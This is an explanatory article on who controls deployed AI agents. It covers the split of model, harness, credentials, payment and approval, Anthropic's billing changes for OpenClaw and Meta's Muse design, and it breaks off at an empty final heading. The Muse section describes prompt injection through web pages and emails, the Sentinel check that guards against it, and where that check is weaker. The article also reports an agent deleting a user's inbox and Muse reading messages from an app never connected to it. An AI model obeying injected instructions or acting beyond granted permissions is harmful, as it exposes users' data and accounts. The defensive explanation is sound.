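# Who owns and controls deployed AI agents: platforms, payment accounts and human approval

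## What an AI agent needs in order to run, and who holds each part

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, websites or accounts. For example, an agent can look up a train, fill in the passenger's name and pay for the seat, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Companies released agents widely in 2024 and 2025 as coding tools, office software, browsers that operate web pages by themselves, and additions to chat services like OpenAI's ChatGPT. The user, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for, rarely holds everything the agent needs to run. The parts are usually split among several parties, most of which can change what the agent does or stop it.

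In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The program makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it finishes or has to ask a person something. The four components Anthropic lists are the model, the harness around it, the tools and the environment where it all runs. This list suits builders but is slightly too coarse for showing who holds what, because "tools" covers both a login to a shop and a payment card, which come from different companies. A division into six parts works better: model, harness, computer, credentials, means of payment and approval rule.

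### A train ticket, step by step

Suppose a user in Lyon types a request for a ticket to Paris on Friday morning, for no more than 80 euros. The harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model can only return text, so to open a web page it writes a command. The harness carries out that command in a browser on some computer and sends back the contents of the page. At the railway's login page, the harness supplies a credential, which is a password, key or digital pass that proves the right to use an account. The model compares the trains and picks one at 62 euros. At the checkout, a rule in the harness pauses the process and asks for approval, which is a person's explicit yes to a particular action before the agent takes it. The user agrees, the bank authorises the card payment and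 the railway issues a ticket in the user's name.

| Part | Its job in the errand | Usual holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Picks each next step | The model provider, which runs the AI model and sells access to it | Change the version, raise the price, cap use, cut off a customer |
| Harness | Carries out the model's commands, keeps the memory, enforces permissions | The agent provider, which supplies the agent product and may also be the model provider | Add or remove tools, rewrite instructions, switch to another model, withdraw the product |
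| Computer | Runs the harness and the browser | The agent provider, a cloud company or the user | Restrict files and network access, inspect what runs there, turn it off |
| Credentials | Open the railway account | The user holds the password; the site operator, here the railway, runs the account system | User: change the password, withdraw access. Site operator: block automated logins, close the account |
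| Means of payment | Pays the 62 euros | The user, under a contract with a bank or card company | User: remove the card, lower its limit. Bank: decline a payment, freeze the card |
| Approval rule | Halts the loop at the checkout | The agent provider sets the options and defaults; the user or the user's employer chooses among them | Require a yes each time, allow a whole class of actions, forbid it |

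Most agent providers do not hold the model. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, sets out three ways to get one in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). An agent provider can develop its own model, send requests to another company's model through an interface called an API, or use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its numerical parameters for download. The authority found that API customers depend most heavily on their supplier. An open-weight model requires more technical skill and a supply of computing power, but its developer cannot switch off a copy already on someone else's server.

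Governments can also cut off access to the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all non-Americans from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the restriction a few weeks later. During those weeks, an agent built on either model would have stopped working for a French user, whatever the terms of the user's contract with the agent provider.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. A harness costs far less to make than a model. Whoever writes it also writes the agent's rules. In Anthropic's example of an agent that handles expense claims, the harness might tell the agent to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,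 2026) surveyed thirty prominent agents and found that seven had an open-source harness or framework, which outsiders can read and adapt. The other 23 were fully closed, and their users can adjust only the settings that the agent provider offers.

Where the computer is located affects what an agent can access. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI holds the model, the harness and the machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal on the user's side, though Anthropic still holds the model. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and any subfolders.

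When an agent works inside an online account, it and the account holder both hold the credentials. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of such agents, notes that the agent does not own the account but exercises privileges the account holder already has. The paper distinguishes ownership of the platform (its servers, code and databases) from the right to use an account there, and both from the authority to decide whether the account holder must act by hand or may use a program. If a passenger uses an agent to buy train tickets on a railway's website, having the password does not by itself settle who has that authority, even though everyone agrees that the railway owns the website and the passenger may buy tickets there.

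Anthropic lets users of its apps set the approval rule for each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation. "Always allow" amounts to a standing permission, which is consent given in advance to a class of actions within stated limits. Other agent providers offer less choice. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, acted without asking for approval once the user had sent a request. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some company platforms the only options are to halt every agent or withdraw the deployment.

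### Four meanings of ownership

Because different parties hold different parts of an agent, "my agent" can refer to owning its software, controlling it, paying for it or being legally responsible for what it does. The user in Lyon doesn't own the software. The model and the closed harness belong to companies, and a subscription buys permission to use them. The parties share control of the agent's operation. The user sets the task and can usually interrupt it, while the model provider chooses which version of the model is on offer. An employer may pay for a subscription that an employee uses, and a traveller may pay for the ticket while the agent provider covers the cost of the model. If the agent books a non-refundable seat on the wrong day, liability law decides who is responsible, and that may not be the party that owns the software, gives the instructions or pays.

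Control is divided in Breeze, a tool from the American software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot holds the harness and automatically selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. The business customer fills in templates, grants permissions and decides whether an action needs approval. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product that neither side fully controls, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. They conclude that no single entity bears clear responsibility in such chains. Their conclusion concerns design and documentation, however, and a court considering a particular loss can still find someone liable if the evidence of who did what has survived.

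### Why the account stands in someone else's name

An AI agent cannot own anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal register of agents, states that no AI system has yet received legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. People and companies have it. According to the paper, companies are treated differently from software because they act through boards of identifiable humans and their officers can be personally liable. An AI system has no body to imprison and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings for a penalty to affect.

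The closest thing to an exception is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which its members govern largely through code on a blockchain. A 2022 law lets the Marshall Islands recognise DAOs as legal persons, and Wyoming has let them form limited liability companies since 2021. The organisation is recognised, not any autonomous system within it, and people still have to register it. Blycha and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who goes further and argues that existing company statutes already allow a program to direct a company, because an operating agreement could give legal effect to whatever an algorithm outputs. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, fears that such entities would escape effective regulation. Even if Bayern is right, the bank's customer would be the company, not the program.

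Opening a bank account requires entering into a contract, which only a legal person can do, and passing an identity check, in which the bank verifies a customer's name and documents or a company's registration and the people behind it. Anti-money-laundering laws in most countries require banks to carry out this check, and many online platforms have checks of their own. An agent can fill in the application form, but it has no passport or company registration, so the railway account and the card have to belong to a person or a company. Blycha and colleagues point out that current identity protocols can establish that an agent exists and that it had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. Some agents do hold money in cryptocurrency wallets, which a program can create without an identity check.

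### How few companies supply the models

The AI Agent Index is the best survey of who supplies what. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to collect 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for business workflows. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and, where possible, the product's own interface, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They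 did not test the agents' behaviour. The developers had four weeks to send corrections; 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 did so substantively.

Almost all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models. A change at one supplier can therefore affect many products on the same day. Leon Staufer, the lead author, warned in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a price rise, an outage or a safety lapse could spread in this way. Nine of the 30 agents, all of them business platforms, let the customer choose among models from different providers, which reduces the dependence more for companies than for private users.

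The market for the agents themselves looks much the same. According to Sensor Tower figures cited by the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. But the authority defines "AI agents" broadly and counts all use of ChatGPT and Gemini, including ordinary chat, so the figure is only a rough guide to the market for programs that carry out tasks such as booking trains. The three firms may also compete with one another despite their high joint share. According to a 2026 OECD policy brief, the supply of foundation models, the large general models on which agents run, has been dynamic over the past three years, but structural risks persist at other layers of the industry. The French authority sees one such risk in access to users. A newcomer can rent a model and launch an agent fairly easily, but it then has to compete with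 Gemini inside Google's Android and Copilot inside Microsoft's office software.

Outsiders can learn little about how safe these products are. The Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each of 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Among business platforms, 66% of entries were empty, compared with 44% among chat agents. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public in English or Mandarin. Some companies may well test more than they publish, but a business choosing a supplier cannot see those tests.

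### Subscriptions and metered billing

Model providers and agent providers charge in two main ways. A subscription is a flat monthly fee with limits on use. Claude Code, for example, cost between 20 and 200 dollars a month at the end of 2025, depending on the plan. Metered billing charges by the token, a small piece of text. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the bill usually distinguishes between tokens the customer sends, tokens the model returns, and cached tokens the model reuses from an earlier request. Returned tokens cost the most because producing them takes more computing. In June 2026, prices ranged from a few US cents per million tokens for the cheapest models to several tens of dollars for the most capable.

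Agents use far more tokens than chat because the loop calls the model repeatedly with a growing record of the task. If each step of the train errand adds 1,500 tokens to the record, and the harness sends the whole record every time, twenty steps send 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 315,000 tokens. At an assumed price of three dollars per million, that costs about 95 cents, not counting the model's replies. Forty steps send 1.23 million tokens, nearly four times as many, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Discounts for cached tokens reduce this effect but don't remove it. The French authority cites research by Longju Bai and colleagues that found agentic work could use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary task. It also cites the consultancy EY, which put the cost of a single AI answer at 4 cents in 2023 and expected a complex agent task to average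 1.20 dollars in 2026.

Under a flat fee, the seller bears the risk that a customer's agent runs all night. Metered pricing moves that risk to the customer, whose bill becomes less predictable, but it lets the customer connect the model directly to other software. An agent provider that pays for its model by the token but charges its own customers a flat monthly fee bears the risk of heavy use itself. Pricing for businesses has been moving towards charging by use. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that since April 2026, Anthropic's business customers have paid a subscription for each user's licence plus a charge for the tokens those users consume. Individual Claude subscribers still pay a flat fee, with an option called Extra Usage that bills them by use once they exceed what their plan includes.

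## A user-run agent on a rented model: OpenClaw and Anthropic's billing rules

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users message it through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can read and change files, send messages, browse the web and run scripts. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it twice in late January 2026, after Anthropic complained that the name sounded too much like Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), by 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. By then Steinberger had joined OpenAI, which promised to keep supporting OpenClaw under an open-source foundation. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*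 (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September, changed installation, memory and security.

An OpenClaw user holds nearly everything the agent needs, but usually not the model. The harness, files, logins and approval settings are on the user's machine, and that copy of the harness will keep running even if the project closes. OpenClaw works with models from several companies, but Steinberger first built it around Claude, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Claude probably handled most of its traffic. Anthropic could therefore change what the agent cost to run without touching anything on the user's computer.

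### Two ways to connect to Claude

OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, *Anthropic*, describes two routes to the model. With an API key, OpenClaw sends requests straight to Anthropic, which charges for every token. OpenClaw can also start the copy of Claude Code on the same computer and hand the request to it. Claude Code then contacts Anthropic under the user's own login, which OpenClaw never reads. Both routes use the same model, but only the Claude Code route can draw on a flat-rate subscription.

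### The cut-off, the credit plan and the pause

In early 2026 many people connected OpenClaw to a Claude subscription and left it running day and night. According to *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, Anthropic responded first by changing a server setting, which disabled several outside harnesses, and then in February by revising its terms to reserve the subscription login for its own products.

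Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced the general cut-off on Friday 3 April. Subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day. Users could keep their Claude login and pay by the token for "extra usage", or switch to an API key. In an email to customers, which a reader posted in the discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic added that the rule would soon apply to every third-party harness. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid bundles, and a refund for anyone who wanted to leave. Subscribers had until 17 April to claim the credit and 90 days to spend it (Anthropic, 2026).

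In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June each plan would get a separate monthly credit for agents: 20 dollars for Pro, the cheapest paid plan, and 100 or 200 dollars for the two Max plans. The credit would pay for outside harnesses, the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents) and "claude -p", a command that lets a script run Claude Code without a person typing. Chat and ordinary Claude Code sessions would keep their old limits. The credit restored some access for OpenClaw users, but at full API prices. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, estimated that subscriptions had until then given agent users 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money bought through the API.

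On 15 June, about two hours after the credit plan began, Anthropic suspended it and withdrew the credit. In *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic stated that nothing had changed and that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. This seemed at odds with the events of April, but OpenClaw's developers had come to treat the Claude Code route as permitted after Anthropic staff told them it was. Practice still varied. In July a blogger connected Pi, another open-source harness, to a Claude plan and found that Anthropic charged for every token as extra usage, as Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) recounts.

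### The rule in December 2026

An OpenClaw user's costs now depend on the login method. If the user has signed in to Claude Code with a Claude plan, requests sent through Claude Code count toward the plan's limits. If the user supplies an API key, Anthropic charges by the token.

Since 7 October some subscribers have also had a monthly credit for the API. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets it at 100 dollars for the smaller Max plan and 200 for the larger, renamed Ultra on 30 October. Teams receive 20 or 100 dollars per seat, up to a total of 500 dollars, and Pro subscribers get nothing. The credit pays only for requests made with an API key from the developer account that the subscriber has linked to the plan, although news of the October change gave the impression that it pays for third-party apps in general. Anthropic doesn't mention OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's API-key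 route sends ordinary API requests, so the credit should cover it. The credit does not cover extra usage in Claude's own apps. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* also excludes third-party apps that charge through "linked billing".

Subscribers have no lasting right to use outside tools on their plans. Anthropic states in *Log in to your Claude account* that it may allow certain outside tools at its discretion and may charge their use to paid credits instead of the plan. It also prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers. One of OpenClaw's methods may break this rule, because OpenClaw sends requests itself with a long-lived token from Claude Code and labels them with a Claude Code version number. Starting the unmodified Claude Code program is safer, since Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* expressly lets users sign in to it with their own subscription,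 though developers may not route customers' requests through plan logins. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice. OpenClaw warns its users that Anthropic can change the billing at any time without a new OpenClaw release.

### What a heavy user would pay

Suppose an OpenClaw agent runs 24 hours a day and calls the model 1,000 times, or about once every minute and a half. Each call sends a record of earlier steps, averaging 100,000 tokens, plus 2,000 new tokens, and the model returns 500. The discount for cached tokens applies to the record, while caching the new tokens costs slightly more than the normal rate.

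Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at 0.20 dollars per million tokens read from the cache, 5 dollars per million written to it and 20 dollars per million returned. The day's bill is 100 × 0.20 + 2 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 dollars, or 4 cents a call. Without caching, the harness would send 102 million tokens at the normal rate of 4 dollars per million, and the bill would be 418 dollars. The table repeats the calculation for a cheaper model and a more expensive one. The more expensive model's price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the calculation assumes the usual 25% surcharge for storing tokens.

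| Model | Price per million tokens, sent / returned | One day, with caching | One day, without caching | 30 days, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $30 | $209 | $900 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $40 | $418 | $1,200 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $60 | $836 | $1,800 |

An Ultra subscriber who ran this agent on Opus 5.5 with an API key would pay 200 dollars a month for the plan and another 1,000 for tokens after the monthly credit. With the Claude Code login, the same subscriber would pay only the 200 dollars, provided the agent stayed within the plan's limits. An agent making 50 calls a day would cost only 60 dollars a month at API prices, which the credit on either Max or Ultra would cover.

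It is hard to say whether the busy agent would fit within the plan, because Anthropic doesn't state the limits in tokens. It describes Max as having five times the weekly allowance of Pro, and Ultra as having ten times. On Max and Ultra, Fable can use only half of the weekly allowance, and Pro subscribers must pay extra for it. If Zed's estimate from May still held, 200 dollars would buy use worth 3,000 to 6,000 dollars, which would be more than enough for the agent. In September subscribers filed a class action alleging that Anthropic misled them about the Max plan, according to ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

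These sums are far below a figure that circulated in April. The Next Web wrote that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use 1,000 to 5,000 dollars' worth of API access. It gave no source or calculation, and the figure can't be traced to its origin. The article also quoted a price for the model Opus 4.6 that Anthropic lists only for the older Opus 4 and 4.1. With working caching, an agent on Opus 5.5 would have to make 25,000 calls of the size assumed above to use 1,000 dollars in a day, or one every three and a half seconds. Without caching it would take about 2,400 calls, so a busy agent in a badly tuned harness could reach 1,000 dollars a day. The figure is not credible as a typical cost. Gaugr, a software vendor, put heavy users' API bills at 100 to 360 dollars a month.

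Some bills are far larger, but employers pay them. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026) reports that Steinberger said he had used about $10 million worth of tokens in one month at OpenAI.

### Capacity or competition

Anthropic said it made the April cut-off because it was short of capacity. Cherny wrote that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and the company's email to customers cited an "outsized strain". The plans already had limits, and OpenClaw's requests counted towards them. But a company that sells flat-rate plans expects most customers to stay well below the limit, and an agent that works all night can use up the whole allowance every week. Weak caching adds to the load, as the table shows. Cherny said the decision was "more about engineering constraints" and contributed code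 to OpenClaw that improved its caching, which Steinberger included in the next release.

Steinberger explained the change differently, accusing Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then shutting out open source. He and Dave Morin, an investor who sits on OpenClaw's board, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week. The timing gives his accusation some support. A month earlier, Anthropic had introduced a feature that let people ask Claude, from their phones, to find and send files on their computers, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026). Claude Code also stayed inside the flat plans, although it too can work for hours unattended. In October, Anthropic began testing Claude Duet, an assistant that continues tasks after the user leaves. Its use counts towards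 the ordinary plan limits, according to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026), so Anthropic now offers something close to OpenClaw for a flat fee.

One reason to discount the accusation is that Steinberger worked for Anthropic's main rival when he made it and had already lost the argument over the name. Another is that the April rule covered closed harnesses as well as open ones, and OpenClaw users could still buy the same models through the API. The two explanations could also both be true. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration something, and commercial interest may explain why it started with other companies' harnesses. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered without Anthropic's internal cost figures.

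Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) observed that the change gave Anthropic tighter control over pricing. A model provider that also sells a harness can charge less for the same tokens in its own product than in a competitor's. This resembles what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges its rivals so much for an essential input that they can't match its retail price. The concept normally applies to dominant firms, and Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google, may not be one. Anthropic has also used its control over pricing to lower prices, charging 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

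### How easily a user can leave

Moving an OpenClaw agent to another company's model takes a new login and a change of settings. The harness, files and connections to messaging apps stay where they are. OpenClaw supports subscription-style access from OpenAI and from three Chinese providers, Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI. Usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes out of the customer's ChatGPT subscription, according to the blog post *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* (2026). OpenAI used the dispute to try to win over Claude's heaviest users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

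Moving an agent to another model costs little directly. The new model has nothing in its cache, so the harness must send the whole record again, which costs about 50 cents for 100,000 tokens at the price of Opus 5.5. A move in the middle of a task also loses some of the old model's stored reasoning, because other models can't read it. Anthropic generally doesn't refund prepaid credits, so a user who has just bought a large bundle loses more.

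Quality is a bigger obstacle to switching. The Decoder considered Anthropic's models the strongest on the market in April, and instructions that a user has spent months adjusting to Claude may work less well with another model. The next provider could also raise its prices. Asked whether OpenAI could keep its terms if demand grew as it had at Anthropic, Steinberger replied, "We're working on it." Zed expects more changes of this kind and advises customers to choose tools that work with several providers. Meta subsidises a free plan for its agent Muse, but that agent runs on Meta's computers.

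Buying Claude from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google doesn't restore the flat fee. These companies charge by the token, and a Claude subscription works only with Anthropic's own servers.

Users depend least on a provider when they run an open-weight model on their own computer, since no provider can cut it off and they pay only for hardware and electricity. Memory limits which models they can run. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. One with 400 billion needs about 200 gigabytes, and the long record of an agent's task takes up additional memory. Home users therefore have to use smaller models, which are more likely to fail at tasks with many steps. Gaugr mentions Google's Gemma 4 as a model to run locally.

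A user can also rent a large open-weight model from a hosting company. That brings back metered billing, but several hosts can offer the same model, and none of them can stop a customer from running it elsewhere. Gaugr estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, would cost 1 to 5 dollars a month for the same use that would cost about 21 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because models differ in how many tokens they need for a task.

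Many users may not need to leave Anthropic to avoid a high bill. Its small model Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as long as each request stays under 100,000 tokens. An agent making 1,000 calls a day of 90,000 tokens each would cost about $280 a month, even without caching. It makes sense to use a cheap model for routine steps and save the expensive one for hard decisions.

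### Spending caps and unexpected bills

A subscription with no extras caps spending, because the agent stops at the usage limit until the limit resets. The risk of extra charges begins when the user turns on usage credits, the current name for extra usage. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, charges then continue until the user reaches a monthly spending limit or the prepaid balance runs out. The user can also set the limit to "unlimited" and turn on auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount. API keys also draw on a prepaid balance, and requests stop when it reaches zero unless auto-reload is on.

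An agent stuck in a loop at night might call Opus 5.5 every five seconds, at 4 cents a call. With a cap of 100 dollars, it stops after 2,500 calls, or about three and a half hours. With no cap and auto-reload on, it spends 691 dollars in a day, or more than 7,000 if caching also fails.

Some unexpected bills come from a wrong setting. Anthropic warns that if an API key is stored under a particular name in a computer's settings, Claude Code will use it instead of the subscription. The customer then pays by the token while believing that the subscription covers the work. To prevent a similar mistake, OpenClaw reports an error if Claude Code fails to start and does not switch to the API by itself. Everyone with a key from the same developer account also shares one balance, so one person's agent can use up a whole team's credit.

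The user bears the loss in nearly all these cases. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for any credit charges that outside tools run up, and the company gives refunds only in limited cases, such as fraud or where local law requires them. The charges arise under the user's contract with Anthropic, and OpenClaw's volunteers are not party to it. Someone who alters the harness or gives it a badly worded task has little ground for complaint. It is less obvious why the user should pay for faults in code that others wrote, but free software seldom has a company behind it that would compensate anyone.

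Users should therefore set a spending cap and turn off auto-reload before letting the agent run unattended. The cap limits only the bill for the model. One OpenClaw agent deleted its user's inbox, and a cap would not have stopped it because deleting email uses very few tokens.

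## An agent on its provider's computer: Meta's Muse

Muse is a personal agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Like OpenClaw, it can handle email, book travel and shop, but it runs in Meta's cloud on Meta's own model, Muse Spark. The user needs only an app, a web browser or WhatsApp. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain on 24 November. By late October it had more than ten million users in the US and Canada, about a quarter of whom used it daily, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Marketing Brew, *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*).

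Meta therefore holds three parts that an OpenClaw user either owns or can replace.

| Part | OpenClaw | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rented from a provider the user picks, or run at home | Meta's Muse Spark |
| Harness | An open-source copy that the user can change | Meta's |
| Computer | The user's own | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| Credentials | On the user's computer | In a protected store on the virtual machine |
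| Means of payment | Whatever the user gives the agent | The user's card, through a wallet called Link |
| Approval rule | The user's settings | Meta's fixed rule for purchases, the user's settings for other tasks |

### A guarded computer for each user

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Tarek Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta's AI laboratory, describes the design in detail. Sheasha starts by assuming that the agent may be under attack, because it reads emails and web pages written by strangers. Any of these messages or pages may contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent, which is called prompt injection. Meta trained the model to resist such attacks but expects some to succeed, so the rest of the design tries to limit the damage.

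Each user gets a virtual machine, or VM, which shares hardware with other VMs but has its own files, memory and browser. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that one user's VM had two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly what a modest laptop has. Meta doesn't guarantee those figures, and they aren't a measure of the AI's power, because the model can run on other servers. The VM doesn't run all the time, but it keeps its files between tasks.

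Meta divides the VM into two areas. The harness, the user's working files and the agent's tools are in a sealed area that Sheasha calls the runtime cell. The password store and other security services run outside it. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has no such rights over the rest of the machine. Separate AI models check what the harness sends to Muse Spark and what comes back for signs of an attack.

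A program called Sentinel, also outside the cell, controls everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. If a malicious web page led Muse to try to email someone's tax return to a stranger, the message would still have to pass Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. The check is probably weaker where the user has already allowed Muse to send email freely, since the malicious message might look like any other.

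Muse also can't read the user's passwords. It works with a substitute value, and the system inserts the real credential only as the request leaves the VM, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*. An attacker who tricked the model into revealing a password would get only the useless substitute. The account is still exposed, because an agent that has logged in can read or change whatever the account allows.

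### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks Muse for hiking boots under 150 dollars. The app passes the message to the user's VM, where the harness adds any relevant details it has stored, such as a shoe size, and sends everything to Muse Spark. The model replies with a command to search several shops. Sentinel checks each outgoing request. If a shop offers a connector, a ready-made link to its systems, Muse uses it. Otherwise, Muse opens the shop's website in its browser. If a shop requires a login, the system supplies the password without showing it to the model.

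Muse picks a pair that costs 138 dollars with delivery, shows the total in the chat and waits. Once the user agrees, payment goes through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Muse pays them with the card or other method saved in the user's wallet. For any other shop, Link issues a single-use virtual card number that works only for the approved purchase. Muse enters that number at checkout, and the real card details stay with Link. Muse then adds the purchase to a log that the user can read.

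Because the card is single-use, a thief who later stole its number from the shop's records could buy nothing with it. But the user has approved only a total, and the boots may not fit or may be cheaper at another shop. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Link's purchase protections cover lost or damaged goods, price drops and free returns, with a return guarantee on eligible purchases. A user could probably send back the wrong size, but Meta doesn't mention compensation for a bad choice by the agent.

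### Which actions need approval

Users must approve every purchase Muse makes, according to Meta's announcement of the UK launch. For other tasks, users can give standing permission and choose how long it lasts. Searching, comparing and planning need no separate approval once the user has connected the relevant apps. Users can also let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

It is less clear whether Muse always needs approval to send email. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that, according to Meta, Muse cannot send an email without approval. That is the default, but in its announcement Meta requires approval every time only for purchases, so users can apparently waive it for email. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start saying yes without reading. Meta therefore has Muse ask only before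 sensitive actions, but this also lets the agent do more without approval.

A standing permission can also cover more than the user realises. One Meta employee got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can include the text of incoming messages. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Reuters then repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. According to Expansión's *Meta quiere que uses Muse, su agente de IA* (2026), they reproduced the access on Android phones and Mac computers but not on iPhones; on the Macs, Muse used screenshots and tools intended for disabled users.

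Meta replied that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That claim may be technically correct on a Mac, where users must allow screen access, but it fits poorly with a permission that is on by default. Either way, someone who chose which apps to connect would reasonably expect Muse to stay out of the others.

### What Meta can see and change

The VM protects a user's data from other users more strongly than from Meta. AI Central notes that company policy, not encryption, restricts Meta employees' access. Some data must also leave the VM because the model has to process a conversation to respond. Sheasha writes that Muse sends out limited data for this purpose and for telemetry, which is technical data about how the program is running.

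Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the VM's contents with its advertising systems. It does use people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they turn this off. It first removes details such as names and phone numbers, and it excludes interactions containing emails or other private messages. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect to Muse automatically if the user has them in the same Meta account centre. Muse can also come across information about people who never signed up, for instance in a calendar invitation. Meta says it doesn't link that information to anyone's Meta account.

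At launch Meta promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, by the end of 2026. Only the user would hold the key to the encrypted machine, so Meta could not look inside. Meta doesn't appear to have shipped it by early December, and the company didn't mention it when describing Muse's protections for the UK launch. The servers that run the model would need equivalent protection, or Meta could read conversations there. AI Central reports that Meta intends to publish the design and submit it to independent audits but has given no dates.

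Encryption would not reduce Meta's control over the software. Muse can't override Sentinel, but Meta wrote Sentinel and can rewrite it, along with the harness, the model and the list of actions that need approval. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) raises the same issue for shops that connect to an agent. A retailer may be content to let an agent check an order's status but want a say before an update lets it request refunds. The article advises businesses to specify in the contract who approves such changes. Consumers accept Meta's standard terms and have no similar chance to negotiate.

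### Security flaws around the launch

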